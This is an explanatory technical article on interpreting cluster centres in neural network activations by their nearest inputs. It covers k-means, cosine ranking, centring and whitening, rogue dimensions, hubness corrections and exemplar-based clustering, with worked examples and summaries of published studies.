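# Interpreting cluster centres in a neural encoder by their nearest inputs

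## What a cluster centre is and what its nearest inputs can show

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody sets in advance. One easy way to find out what the numbers represent is to sort many of these lists into groups of similar ones, average each group, and look at the inputs whose lists are closest to the average. Researchers then name each group after what those inputs have in common.

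Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, grouped the words of very long prompts by the vectors that Qwen3.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, computes for them. They wanted to make the models faster and had no interest in naming the groups, but they printed a few. In one group, these are the three words closest to the average, each with a little of its surroundings:

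- the shrinking *habitats*, and the urgent
- to maintaining *ecosystems* is needed
- helps preserve *biodiversity* and the

The members most similar to the group's average have a similarity of about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Almost any reader would label the group "the environment" after seeing these. That label doesn't fit the least similar members that Kobayashi and colleagues list, which have a similarity of about 0.68 and come from passages on Arabic numerals, the croissant in the 19th century and the management of HIV.

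### Encoders, activations and k-means

An encoder is a neural network, or its layers up to a chosen point, that turns an input into a vector, called the input's activation. In a vision network the input is often a patch of an image. In a language model it is usually a single word in its context, so the same word has a different activation in every sentence. Context can matter more than the word itself. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes a learned vector in a small story-writing model that is associated with passages about fighting, yet can be active on "the" and inactive on "quarrel" right beside it.

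The hope that similar activations mean similar inputs goes back at least to Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences, then clustered its activations. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups, and the nouns split further into animate and inanimate ones, although nobody had given the network those categories.

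K-means is the standard way to form the groups. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the procedure starts from k provisional centres, often k activations picked at random. It then alternates two steps:

1. Assign: every activation x joins the cluster whose centre μ is nearest, meaning the one with the smallest squared distance ‖x − μ‖².
2. Average: each centre moves to the mean of the activations that have just joined it.

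After the centres move, some activations may be nearer to a different centre, so the procedure assigns and averages again until no activation changes cluster. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between activations and their centres, so the procedure always stops, though a different starting point can produce different clusters. Each cluster's centre is the final mean of its activations, and its members are the inputs that produced those activations.

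Suppose an encoder gives four words two-number activations: *river* (4, 0), *lake* (4, 2), *loan* (1, 3) and *tax* (0, 4). K-means starts with one centre on *river* and one on *lake*. *Loan* is at squared distance 18 from *river* and 10 from *lake*, and *tax* is at 32 and 20, so both join *lake*'s cluster. Averaging each cluster leaves *river*'s centre at (4, 0) and moves *lake*'s to (1.67, 3). *Lake* is now at squared distance 4 from *river*'s centre and 6.4 from its own, so it moves to *river*'s cluster. The new centres are (4, 1) for *river* and *lake* and (0.5, 3.5) for *loan* and *tax*, and another round of assignment changes nothing.

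It remains to rank the inputs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For *lake* and the centre (4, 1), the top is 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 18 and the lengths are 4.47 and 4.12, which gives 0.976. The whole ranking for that centre is:

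| Input | Activation | Cosine similarity to (4, 1) | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lake* | (4, 2) | 0.976 | yes |
| *river* | (4, 0) | 0.970 | yes |
| *loan* | (1, 3) | 0.537 | no |
| *tax* | (0, 4) | 0.243 | no |

A reader would call this cluster "water". No word sits at its centre, (4, 1). This can matter in a real network because, as Rumbelow (2026) points out in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the mean of a set of activations may be something the model never produces. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a fifth word at (40, 10) would score exactly 1 and rank first, even though it is 37 units from the centre and *tax* is only 5 units away. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid that mismatch with spherical k-means, which first scales every vector to length 1 and then assigns vectors to clusters by cosine similarity.

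### Where learned centres occur

The simplest way to get cluster centres is to run k-means on the activations of a trained model. *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020) did this with vectors for words in context and got groups much like those from a topic model, an older statistical technique that finds words which tend to occur in the same documents. *ColBERTv2* (2021), a paper on text search, shows one cluster of photography words and another of tornado words. Roughly 90% of the clusters in that system contain 16 distinct words or fewer, so vocabulary may explain many of them as well as topic does. A cluster need not consist mostly of one word, though. In two of Kobayashi and colleagues' prompts, about 90% of the clusters had no word that made up more than half of their members. A 2026 experiment did much the same with the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

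Other centres are learned during training. Tamkin and colleagues added a codebook, a set of learned vectors called "codes", to each layer of a language model and trained the model further. The altered network compares each activation a with every code c by cosine similarity, keeps the few codes that score highest, and passes on their sum in place of a. Training determines each code directly, rather than defining it as the average of a particular set of activations. The obvious way to interpret a code is to read the inputs that select it.

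In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) trained 1,000 "prototypes" on image-patch features from DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. For each prototype, they ranked photographs by how strongly the prototype was active on them, and they gave the prototypes names such as "airplanes", "zebra" and "tennis". An optional step uses a separate image model to pick 20 pictures that resemble each other from the strongest candidates. This makes the galleries cleaner, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the raw ranking was coherent.

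Mixture models describe the activations as overlapping clouds, each with its own mean. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of mixture model, the mixture of factor analysers.

### A centre is a place, a direction is a score

Few people have tested lists of nearest inputs to cluster centres directly, so much of the evidence comes from two related habits of reading.

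Researchers have long interpreted single neurons this way. They list the inputs on which a neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, has its highest values, and look for what those inputs share. Because one neuron is often active on several unrelated things, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters a neuron's top images by their activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it encodes an activation h as z = f(W_e h + b_e) and rebuilds h as g(W_d z + b_d). The code z has far more entries than h, but training keeps most of them inactive on any one input. Each entry, together with its direction, is a latent, and researchers name the latent after the inputs on which its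 entry is largest.

Neurons and latents are directions, unlike cluster centres, which are points. The basic score along a direction is the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula, and it can grow without limit. The direction (4, 1) gives *lake* a score of 18, a word at (8, 4) a score of 36, and a word at (40, 20) a score of 180. A centre has members around it, so an activation can go past it, and the cluster has a size and a farthest member that we can read. Ranking by cosine obscures this difference because it uses only the direction in which the centre lies. Cluster membership also depends on the centre's position.

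In a small test, Shafran and colleagues altered a language model's activations while it wrote and had another model grade the text for fluency and for presence of the intended concept. Moving activations part of the way towards a centre scored 0.24 on average over 100 centres, while adding the centre to the activation, as if it were a direction, scored 0.124. With SAE latents, moving towards the latent instead of adding it lowered the score from 0.195 to 0.177. That drop is too small to mean much when individual scores spread by about 0.2, so the result for centres is more convincing.

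Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and clustering also differ in what they can separate. An SAE assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features, whereas clustering does not, and Rumbelow notes that being near both centre A and centre B does not make an activation A plus B. In her example, a colour word's activation has a strong component for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and a still weaker one for grammatical role. Coarse clusters would group French and English words for the same colour, while finer ones would split each colour by language and then by grammar. No cluster at any level would represent "French" alone. A label based on the nearest inputs will therefore tend to name the strongest component the members share.

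Directions have their own problem, which matters when evidence from SAEs is used as evidence about clusters. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored image patches by their dot product with directions for known concepts. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. The highest-scoring patches were reliable evidence of the concept, but most of the rest were hard to tell from noise. This result doesn't establish whether cosine rankings around a cluster centre decay in the same way, but there too the top-ranked inputs may not represent the rest.

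### Three questions about a label

Someone who reads a list and writes down "the environment" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own check:

1. Do the listed inputs share a property?
2. Does that property mark off the whole cluster from other inputs?
3. Does the network use it?

A list of nearest inputs can show only whether those inputs have something in common. For example, another of Kobayashi and colleagues' clusters comes from a test prompt full of lines that assign a number to an invented name such as "troubled-arena". All ten of the nearest members they saved are negative adjectives, including *troubled*, *weary*, *abusive* and *ashamed*, but the least similar members include other parts of the same lines. "Negative adjectives" describes the core of the cluster, and the few saved examples cannot show how far that core extends.

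To distinguish a cluster, a label must also name a property that inputs outside the cluster generally lack. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that standard, a label fails if many of the cluster's members lack the property or if many inputs in other clusters have it.

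It is even harder to tell from the nearest inputs whether the network uses the property. Tamkin and colleagues note that a code active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" suggests a hypothesis about fire but is no evidence of a causal role. When they tested for a causal role by switching on the fire codes, the share of generated stories that mentioned fire rose from 2.5% to 100%. The network has to pass its information through their codes, but a researcher computes k-means centres afterwards, and the network may do nothing that corresponds to them.

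The inputs nearest a cluster centre can share a property that most of the cluster lacks, as in this invented example. A parcel company has a network that reads customers' messages and predicts who will ask for a refund. One cluster has 5,000 messages, and the ten nearest its centre are all about broken glassware, so an analyst labels the cluster "broken glass". When she reads the whole cluster, she finds that only 400 messages mention glass. The others are about late parcels, wrong sizes and missing parts, and another 1,600 messages about broken glass are in other clusters. All 5,000 messages are short and angry and open with an order number. The ten nearest came from customers of one glassware shop who had filled in the same form, so their activations were close together and happened to be close to the centre. When she edits the messages, changing "glass" to "wooden" doesn't affect the refund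 prediction, but deleting the order number lowers it.

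## Preparing the vectors and ranking inputs by cosine similarity

The river-and-lake example ranked activations exactly as the encoder produced them. On a real language model the same calculation can return a list that mostly reflects one oversized coordinate, or the place of a word in its text. A few steps before the ranking prevent most of this:

```
choose a layer, a unit (token, sentence or patch),
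       a number of clusters K and a list length n

for each text or image:
    run the encoder and take the activations at the chosen layer
    discard padding, special tokens and activations of extreme length
    if the unit is a sentence: average the rest into one vector
    store each vector with a pointer to its input and context

m = average of all stored vectors
for each stored vector a:
    a = a - m                     # centre
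    a = a / s, number by number   # optional; s = standard deviations
    a = a / length(a)             # scale to length 1

run k-means on the vectors to get K centres
for each centre c:
    score every stored vector: (a · c) / length(c)
    print the n inputs with the highest scores, in context
```

The researcher should save m and s, because any input scored later needs the same treatment. A centre that someone else computed from raw vectors needs it too, because its cosine with a centred input is meaningless until m is also subtracted from the centre.

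### Layer, unit and position

No layer suits every question. Shafran and colleagues, whose mixture models start from k-means centres, worked at about one third and two thirds of the depth of two language models (layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B). Comparing two depths at least shows whether a cluster exists at only one of them. The final layer of a language model needs more caution because the model predicts the next word directly from it, so two passages can be close there because the same word is likely to follow them, even if they are about different things.

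The choice of unit limits what a cluster's label can describe. In a language model the smallest unit is the token, a word or piece of a word, and token clusters suit questions about words in context. For questions about whole sentences, researchers either average the token vectors, which weakens the influence of any single word, or take the last one. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence, but it also depends heavily on how the sentence ends. In a vision network, patches suit questions about objects and textures, and the printed list of nearest inputs should show each patch inside its photograph.

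Some positions need to be removed whatever the unit. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these "massive activations" through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add huge values to a few coordinates at a few tokens, the values persist through the middle of the network, and one or a few late layers cancel them. In Qwen3 8B they arise at layer 7 of 36 and remain until the last two layers, so a layer at one third or two thirds of the depth contains them.

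*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the tokens concerned as the first token and others "with little semantic importance". Dropping the first token alone isn't enough. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested a set of models on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found peaks at both "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun and colleagues find that the vectors at such positions are nearly constant. K-means would therefore tend to put them in their own cluster, and the inputs nearest its centre would share only a position.

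These outliers also distort the average. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) puts their size at hundreds or even thousands of times that of other tokens. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a single coordinate of 17,536 at the first token. If every 512-token passage began with such a value, the average of that coordinate would shift by about 34, and centring would subtract that shift from every ordinary token. The outliers therefore have to be discarded before averaging. The largest coordinate was 378 in a version of the same model modified to use gated attention, so the problem varies from model to model. A simple rule is to measure the length of every activation at the chosen layer and discard those more than ten times as long as the median. The figure of ten is arbitrary, but the exact cut-off rarely matters with outliers this large.

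### What a shared offset does to the ranking

Even ordinary activations usually share a large average, so they point away from zero in roughly the same direction, and two unrelated inputs can have a high cosine similarity. This unevenness is called anisotropy and is usually measured by the average cosine between random pairs. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) got 0.997 for the last layer of GPT-2, 0.954 for RoBERTa, 0.821 for BERT, and 0.059 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. A similarity of 0.94 to a cluster centre, like that of *habitats* in the environment cluster, is hard to interpret without knowing the average for random pairs in the same model.

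A small example shows how the offset can change the order of a list. Suppose that the average of all activations is (10, 0, 0), that a cluster has its centre at c = (10, 1, 0), and that two inputs have the activations x = (10, 0.2, 0) and y = (10, 1, 0.5). For y, the top of the cosine fraction is 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 101. The lengths of y and c are 10.062 and 10.050, which gives 101 / 101.125 = 0.9988. For x, the top is 100.2 and the lengths are 10.002 and 10.050, which gives 0.9968. So y comes first. Centring subtracts (10, 0, 0) from everything and leaves c = (0, 1, 0):

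| Input | Raw activation | Raw cosine to c | Centred activation | Centred cosine to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 0.2, 0) | 0.9968 | (0, 0.2, 0) | 1.00 |
| y | (10, 1, 0.5) | 0.9988 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.89 |

After centring, x ranks first. A large shared offset makes raw cosine similarity a measure of distance. When two vectors share an offset of length 10 and differ by a small distance d at right angles to it, their cosine is approximately 1 − d²/(2 × 10²). Input x is 0.8 from the centre and y is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.9968 for x and 0.9988 for y, matching the raw scores in the table. Centred cosine instead compares directions away from the average, and both x and the cluster differ from the average only along the second coordinate.

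Centred cosine is the better choice when the label should name what sets the cluster apart from ordinary inputs. But it is sensitive to small changes in inputs near the average, such as x, which is only 0.2 away. Adding 0.2 to the third coordinate of both inputs lowers the centred cosine of x from 1.00 to 0.71 and that of y from 0.89 to 0.82, so y ranks above x again. Printing each input's centred length beside its cosine is useful because an input that hardly differs from the average is a poor example, even if its cosine is high.

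### Rogue dimensions

The offset need not spread over many coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Term i is the contribution of coordinate i, and the terms add up to the cosine. In the example above, the first coordinate contributes 0.989 of the raw cosine of 0.9988 for y. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for four models with 768 coordinates each. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99% or more of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97%. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions. In word2vec, the largest contributor accounted for 3%.

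A coordinate that is large but constant mostly raises all the scores together. A coordinate that is large and also varies a lot is worse, because it determines which pairs count as similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and correlated the new similarities with the old. After they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three.

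These coordinates may have little effect on the network's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant ones to zero in XLNet and GPT-2, the predicted words barely changed. BERT showed a milder mismatch between the coordinates' influence on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions. The coordinates were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. A list ranked by raw cosine similarity could therefore look orderly because of punctuation or position, reflected in coordinates that barely affect the model's predictions.

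Their remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is the optional line in the pseudocode. They tested this by comparing cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly every layer of every model, apart from the early layers of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because subtracting a coordinate's average leaves its variance unchanged. After standardising, late layers did as well as middle ones or better, so when a late layer produces poor lists, the cause may be the use of cosine similarity on uncorrected vectors.

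Those models date from 2018 and 2019. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, some with seven billion parameters, and found one number that predicts when cosine has trouble. It is the variance of the most variable coordinate divided by the total variance of all coordinates:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
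|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.150 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.032 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.003 |

On the ten encoders with a share below 0.01, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human judgements by only 0.001. On the nine above 0.01, the best alternative improved it by 0.055, from a cosine baseline of 0.324. Nearly all of that gain came from a measure that replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector, so that a giant coordinate counts only as the highest rank. The two columns of the table measure different things. Random pairs are more alike in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet cosine works well on E5-large and badly on Qwen.

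Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. On the nine crowded encoders, this raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%, whereas removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because there they carried real information. Whether to apply the correction should therefore depend on the measurement. The line at 0.01 is only where Parupudi divided the encoders. All the tests used pairs of short texts, most of them English, and none involved ranking inputs around cluster centres.

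For clusters, standardising is more convenient than switching to ranks. K-means uses distances between vectors, so if a researcher clusters by distance and then lists the nearest inputs by rank correlation, those inputs may belong to another cluster.

### Whitening

Standardising treats each coordinate separately, so it misses a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many of them. Whitening deals with those as well. Ono and colleagues compute the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together, and factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions of greatest variance in order, and Λ holds the variance along each. The whitened vector is

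z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(a − m)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, expresses the result in the new directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and rotates the result back to the original coordinates. Afterwards, all directions have equal variance. Some directions originally have almost no variance, so Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to each value in Λ to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

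Whitening reduced the average cosine of random pairs in GPT-2 from 0.997 to 0.001. It also raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's similarities and human ratings on WordSim-353, a standard set of word pairs, from 0.263 to 0.620. Encoders whose training already spreads out their vectors don't show these gains. For one such version of BERT, whitening lowered the score on a sentence benchmark from 0.840 to 0.786. A likely drawback of whitening is that it stretches the directions of least variance, along with any noise they contain.

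Preparing the vectors in this way can reverse a conclusion. Ono and colleagues studied a test that uses cosine similarity to measure which words a model associates with each other. With raw GPT-2 vectors, weapons came out as more "pleasant" than musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, instruments came out as more pleasant, with an effect size of 1.05. In 22 of 70 combinations of model and test, the result gained or lost statistical significance. Someone naming clusters therefore has good reason to list the nearest inputs under two preparations, such as centring and standardising, and to distrust a label that fits only one of the lists.

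### When Euclidean distance and Gaussian likelihood give the same list

For an input vector a of length 1 and a centre c, the squared Euclidean distance is

‖a − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2‖c‖ cos(a, c)

For any one centre, everything on the right-hand side except the cosine is the same for all inputs, so the nearest inputs by distance are those with the highest cosine. This holds for a centre of any length. If the inputs aren't scaled, ranking by distance and ranking by cosine can give different orders. In the worked example, y is 0.5 from the centre and x is 0.8 away, so y ranks first by distance. Centring doesn't change this because it shifts every point by the same amount. After centring and scaling to length 1, x is at distance 0 from the unit vector in the centre's direction and y is at 0.46, so x ranks first by both distance and cosine.

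The formula also shows that Euclidean distance and cosine can still disagree when comparing two centres for the same input, because ‖c‖ differs between the centres. Ordinary k-means may then assign an input to one cluster even though it has a higher cosine with the centre of another. Spherical k-means, which Kobayashi and colleagues used, avoids this by scaling the centres to length 1 too. In Parupudi's tests, Euclidean distance on unscaled vectors trailed cosine by 0.006 on the crowded encoders and by 0.0002 on the others, so this choice matters less than dealing with rogue dimensions.

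Both measures ignore the shape of the cluster. A Gaussian description gives each cluster a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, and scores an input by its log-likelihood:

log p(a) = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ) + constant

A deviation counts for less in directions where the cluster is wide. Take the uncentred x and y again, and suppose the cluster has a standard deviation of 1 along the second coordinate and 0.1 along the third. The quadratic term is 0.8²/1² = 0.64 for x and 0.5²/0.1² = 25 for y, so x comes first. If the spread were equal in every direction, y would come first, because likelihood and Euclidean distance then always give the same ranking. If the inputs also have length 1, cosine gives that ranking too. Whitening only partly accounts for the cluster's spread, because Euclidean distance between whitened vectors ranks inputs as a Gaussian would if it had the covariance of the whole dataset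 instead of the cluster's own.

Shafran and colleagues use likelihood to pick the contexts from which they label a region, 25 for each. A full covariance matrix for thousands of clusters would be impractical, so they allow each cluster ten directions of its own and let all clusters share the remaining noise. To assign an input, they use a different quantity, the responsibility of cluster k:

R_k(a) = π_k p(a | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(a | j)

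Here π_k is the overall weight of the cluster. Responsibility is a poor basis for a list of typical inputs because it measures how well a cluster fits an input relative to the other clusters. An input far from every cluster can therefore have a responsibility close to 1 for the cluster that fits it best.

### Hubs

Good preparation doesn't remove every false neighbour. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) notes that because of hubs, neighbour lists often contain the same objects whatever the query.

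Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs among 50,000 short passages in each of five language models. They represented each passage by the last-layer vector of its last token and listed its ten nearest neighbours. If appearances were spread evenly, every passage would be in ten lists, and they counted a passage as a hub if it was in 100 or more. Using a distance that ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, they found 156 hubs in Pythia-6.9B on one dataset, the largest of which was in 455 lists. Llama-3-8B had 34 hubs, and the largest was in 164 lists. The hubs tended to appear in the lists of passages that were not similar to them in meaning.

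Image encoders have the same problem. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, counted how often each image appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours. With DINOv3 vectors for ImageNet photographs, the most frequent 1% of images appeared eight times as often as the average image, and 20% of images appeared in no list at all. For the older DINOv2, the figures were 4.4 times and 10%. Without hubs, one would expect the most frequent 1% to appear a little over twice as often as average, and under 1% of images to appear in no list.

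The usual explanation for hubs is that distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, so a point slightly nearer than others to the average of the data is slightly nearer to almost everything and appears on many lists. Salvy and colleagues add that a high number of dimensions does not produce hubs by itself. Points spread evenly over a sphere have none, but hubs appear when density is uneven, because a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side. Scaling to length 1 therefore only partly solves the problem. Averaged over the data they tested, it reduced the excess of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 times the average, and the share of images in no list from 20% to 12%.

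Some hubs are junk inputs. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found 268 texts in a newsgroup collection that were empty or contained only spaces, and ten of these were each among the neighbours of more than 100 other texts. Such inputs can be deleted before clustering without losing anything useful.

All these studies counted neighbours of inputs, and a cluster centre is an average, so the figures may not carry over. Anyone with a set of lists can check directly:

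1. For every centre, list the n nearest inputs from the whole dataset. If each list contains only the cluster's own members, no input can appear twice and the check is useless.
2. Count the lists in which each input appears.
3. Compare the highest counts with the average, which is K × n divided by the number of inputs.

With 1,000 centres, lists of 20 and 100,000 inputs, each input appears in 0.2 lists on average. If the lists were filled at random, we would expect fewer than one input in the whole dataset to appear in five or more. A few dozen such inputs would therefore be worth reading. Some will be harmless, since several neighbouring clusters about cookery can reasonably share a recipe. But an input that appears under cookery, tax law and football is a hub, and it should not influence any of the three labels.

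Where there are many hubs, a correction can push them down the lists. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the available methods into centring and scaling, and notes that scaling works better for matching text with images. The scaling method that did best in Salvy and colleagues' comparison adjusts the distance between inputs i and j like this:

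d′ᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ × μ̄ / √(μᵢμⱼ)

Here μᵢ is the average distance from input i to its own nearest neighbours, and μ̄ is the average of all the μᵢ. The method repeats the adjustment until the μᵢ are equal. Ten rounds were enough, and they left practically no hubs. For a list around a cluster centre, a single round amounts to dividing each input's distance by √μᵢ. Suppose one input is 0.50 from the centre with μ = 0.25, and another is 0.60 away with μ = 0.64. Their adjusted distances are 0.50/0.5 = 1.0 and 0.60/0.8 = 0.75, so the second now ranks above the first. The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) measures hubs and offers several corrections.

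Correcting for hubs modestly improves how well nearest neighbours match in meaning. In one widely used sentence encoder, a pair of corrections cut Nielsen and Hansen's measure of hubs from 11.45 to 1.88, but the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell only from 32.4% to 30.0%. On two other datasets, where hubs were already rare, the error rate hardly changed. The correction can also make a cluster's list of nearest inputs worse, because it demotes inputs in dense regions, and the cluster's dense core may be what the label should describe. It is safer to keep reading the original list and use the corrected one as a check.

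## Choosing the centre and checking that the cluster is reproducible

The mean of a cluster can misrepresent its members. Suppose k-means has merged two unrelated groups, so that half of a cluster's activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and every member has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. A stray input at (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine similarity of 1, so it heads the list of nearest inputs even though it belongs to neither group.

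Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar point out in *A Comparison of Document Clustering Techniques* that comparing a document with a cluster's mean amounts to averaging its similarity to all the documents in the cluster. For vectors of length 1, the dot product with the mean is that average, and the cosine is the average divided by the mean's length, which is the same for every input. The ranking therefore favours inputs that are fairly similar to the whole cluster over inputs that are very similar to one part of it. A quick precaution is to run k-means with k = 2 on the cluster's members and list the inputs nearest each of the two new centres. If the two lists need different labels, the cluster should be split.

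### Why a loose cluster looks tight from its centre

The length of the mean measures how tightly the members agree. Take N members a₁ to a_N, each of length 1, and write m for their mean and R for the length of m. The average cosine between the members and the centre is

(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ · m) / R = (m · m) / R = R² / R = R

The average cosine over all pairs of members, counting each member's pair with itself, is

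(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ = m · m = R²

In a large cluster, members with an average similarity of 0.25 to each other have an average similarity of 0.5 to the centre. The average similarity to the centre, R, is never more than 1, so it is always at least as high as the average similarity between members and can make the cluster look tighter than it is. Squaring R corrects this.

Small clusters need a further correction because a member's cosine with itself is always 1. If s is the average over pairs of different members, then

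R² = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) s

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) derives this formula for differences between word vectors, and notes that 50 unrelated vectors still average about 0.14 with their own mean. The effect is larger in smaller clusters:

| Average cosine between different members | Average to centre, N = 5 | N = 50 | N very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
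| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Because each input contributes to its cluster's centre, five inputs with nothing in common look almost as close to their centre as the members of a large cluster whose average similarity to each other is 0.2. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Group average agglomerative clustering* excludes self-pairs from its measure of cluster coherence for the same reason. If only the average similarity to the centre, R, and the cluster size, N, are available, the average similarity between members is s = (N R² − 1)/(N − 1). With R = 0.5, s is 0.17 for a cluster of 10 and 0.25 for a cluster of 1,000.

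You can't use R to tell a merged cluster from a single loose one, though. The two perpendicular groups above have R = 0.71, and so does a large single group in which every pair of members has a cosine of 0.5. R is also of little use on uncentred vectors, because their shared offset pushes it towards 1 in every cluster.

### Reading from the mean or from a real activation

The alternative to a mean is an activation that the network actually produced. Rumbelow builds clusters around such activations, which she calls exemplars. Her method, Exemplar Partitioning, works like this:

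1. Centre a sample of activations, scale them to length 1 and measure the distances between pairs. Set a threshold at a low percentile p of those distances, for example the 1st.
2. Go through the activations in a stream. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the activation joins that exemplar's region. If none is close enough, the activation becomes a new exemplar.
3. Stop when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no exemplar.

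An exemplar stays fixed, whereas a running mean shifts as its cluster grows, and the shift changes which activations join the cluster next. Rumbelow avoided running means during construction because, in her experience, they often produced huge regions that drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the stream. K-means is less prone to this because it goes back and reassigns every activation.

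The method also stores the mean of each region's members, so the two kinds of centre can be compared on the same regions. Rumbelow did this with AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools", on layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-2B-it. She scored each text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens and a region's mean. For each concept she picked the region that best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 without it, and tried that region on 72 new texts. She then repeated the procedure with exemplars. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance:

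| Percentile p | Regions | Mean | Exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

Means did better than exemplars at every setting. The gap was largest at p = 1, where means scored highest and exemplars lowest, and nearly closed at p = 0.5. Because the gap varied this much and there was only one build per setting, its size is hard to predict.

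The result favours the mean over an arbitrary member, since an exemplar is whichever activation arrived first and may sit near the edge of its region. A better-chosen real activation, such as the member closest to the mean, might do as well or better, but Rumbelow didn't test one. The benchmark also measures detection of concepts that somebody has already named, not whether a reader would arrive at the right name from a list of nearest inputs. A classifier trained on word counts scored 0.931, so a region can do well on these concepts by tracking vocabulary.

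A smaller comparison in the same paper is closer to interpreting a centre by reading a list of its nearest inputs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow ranked tokens by their cosine with each centre, kept up to 100, and looked for the SAE latent whose top tokens overlapped most with that list. The overlap score is 1 for identical lists. With about 20,000 regions, it averaged 0.295 for means and 0.252 for exemplars. With 203 regions, it averaged 0.335 and 0.340, so the mean no longer had an advantage.

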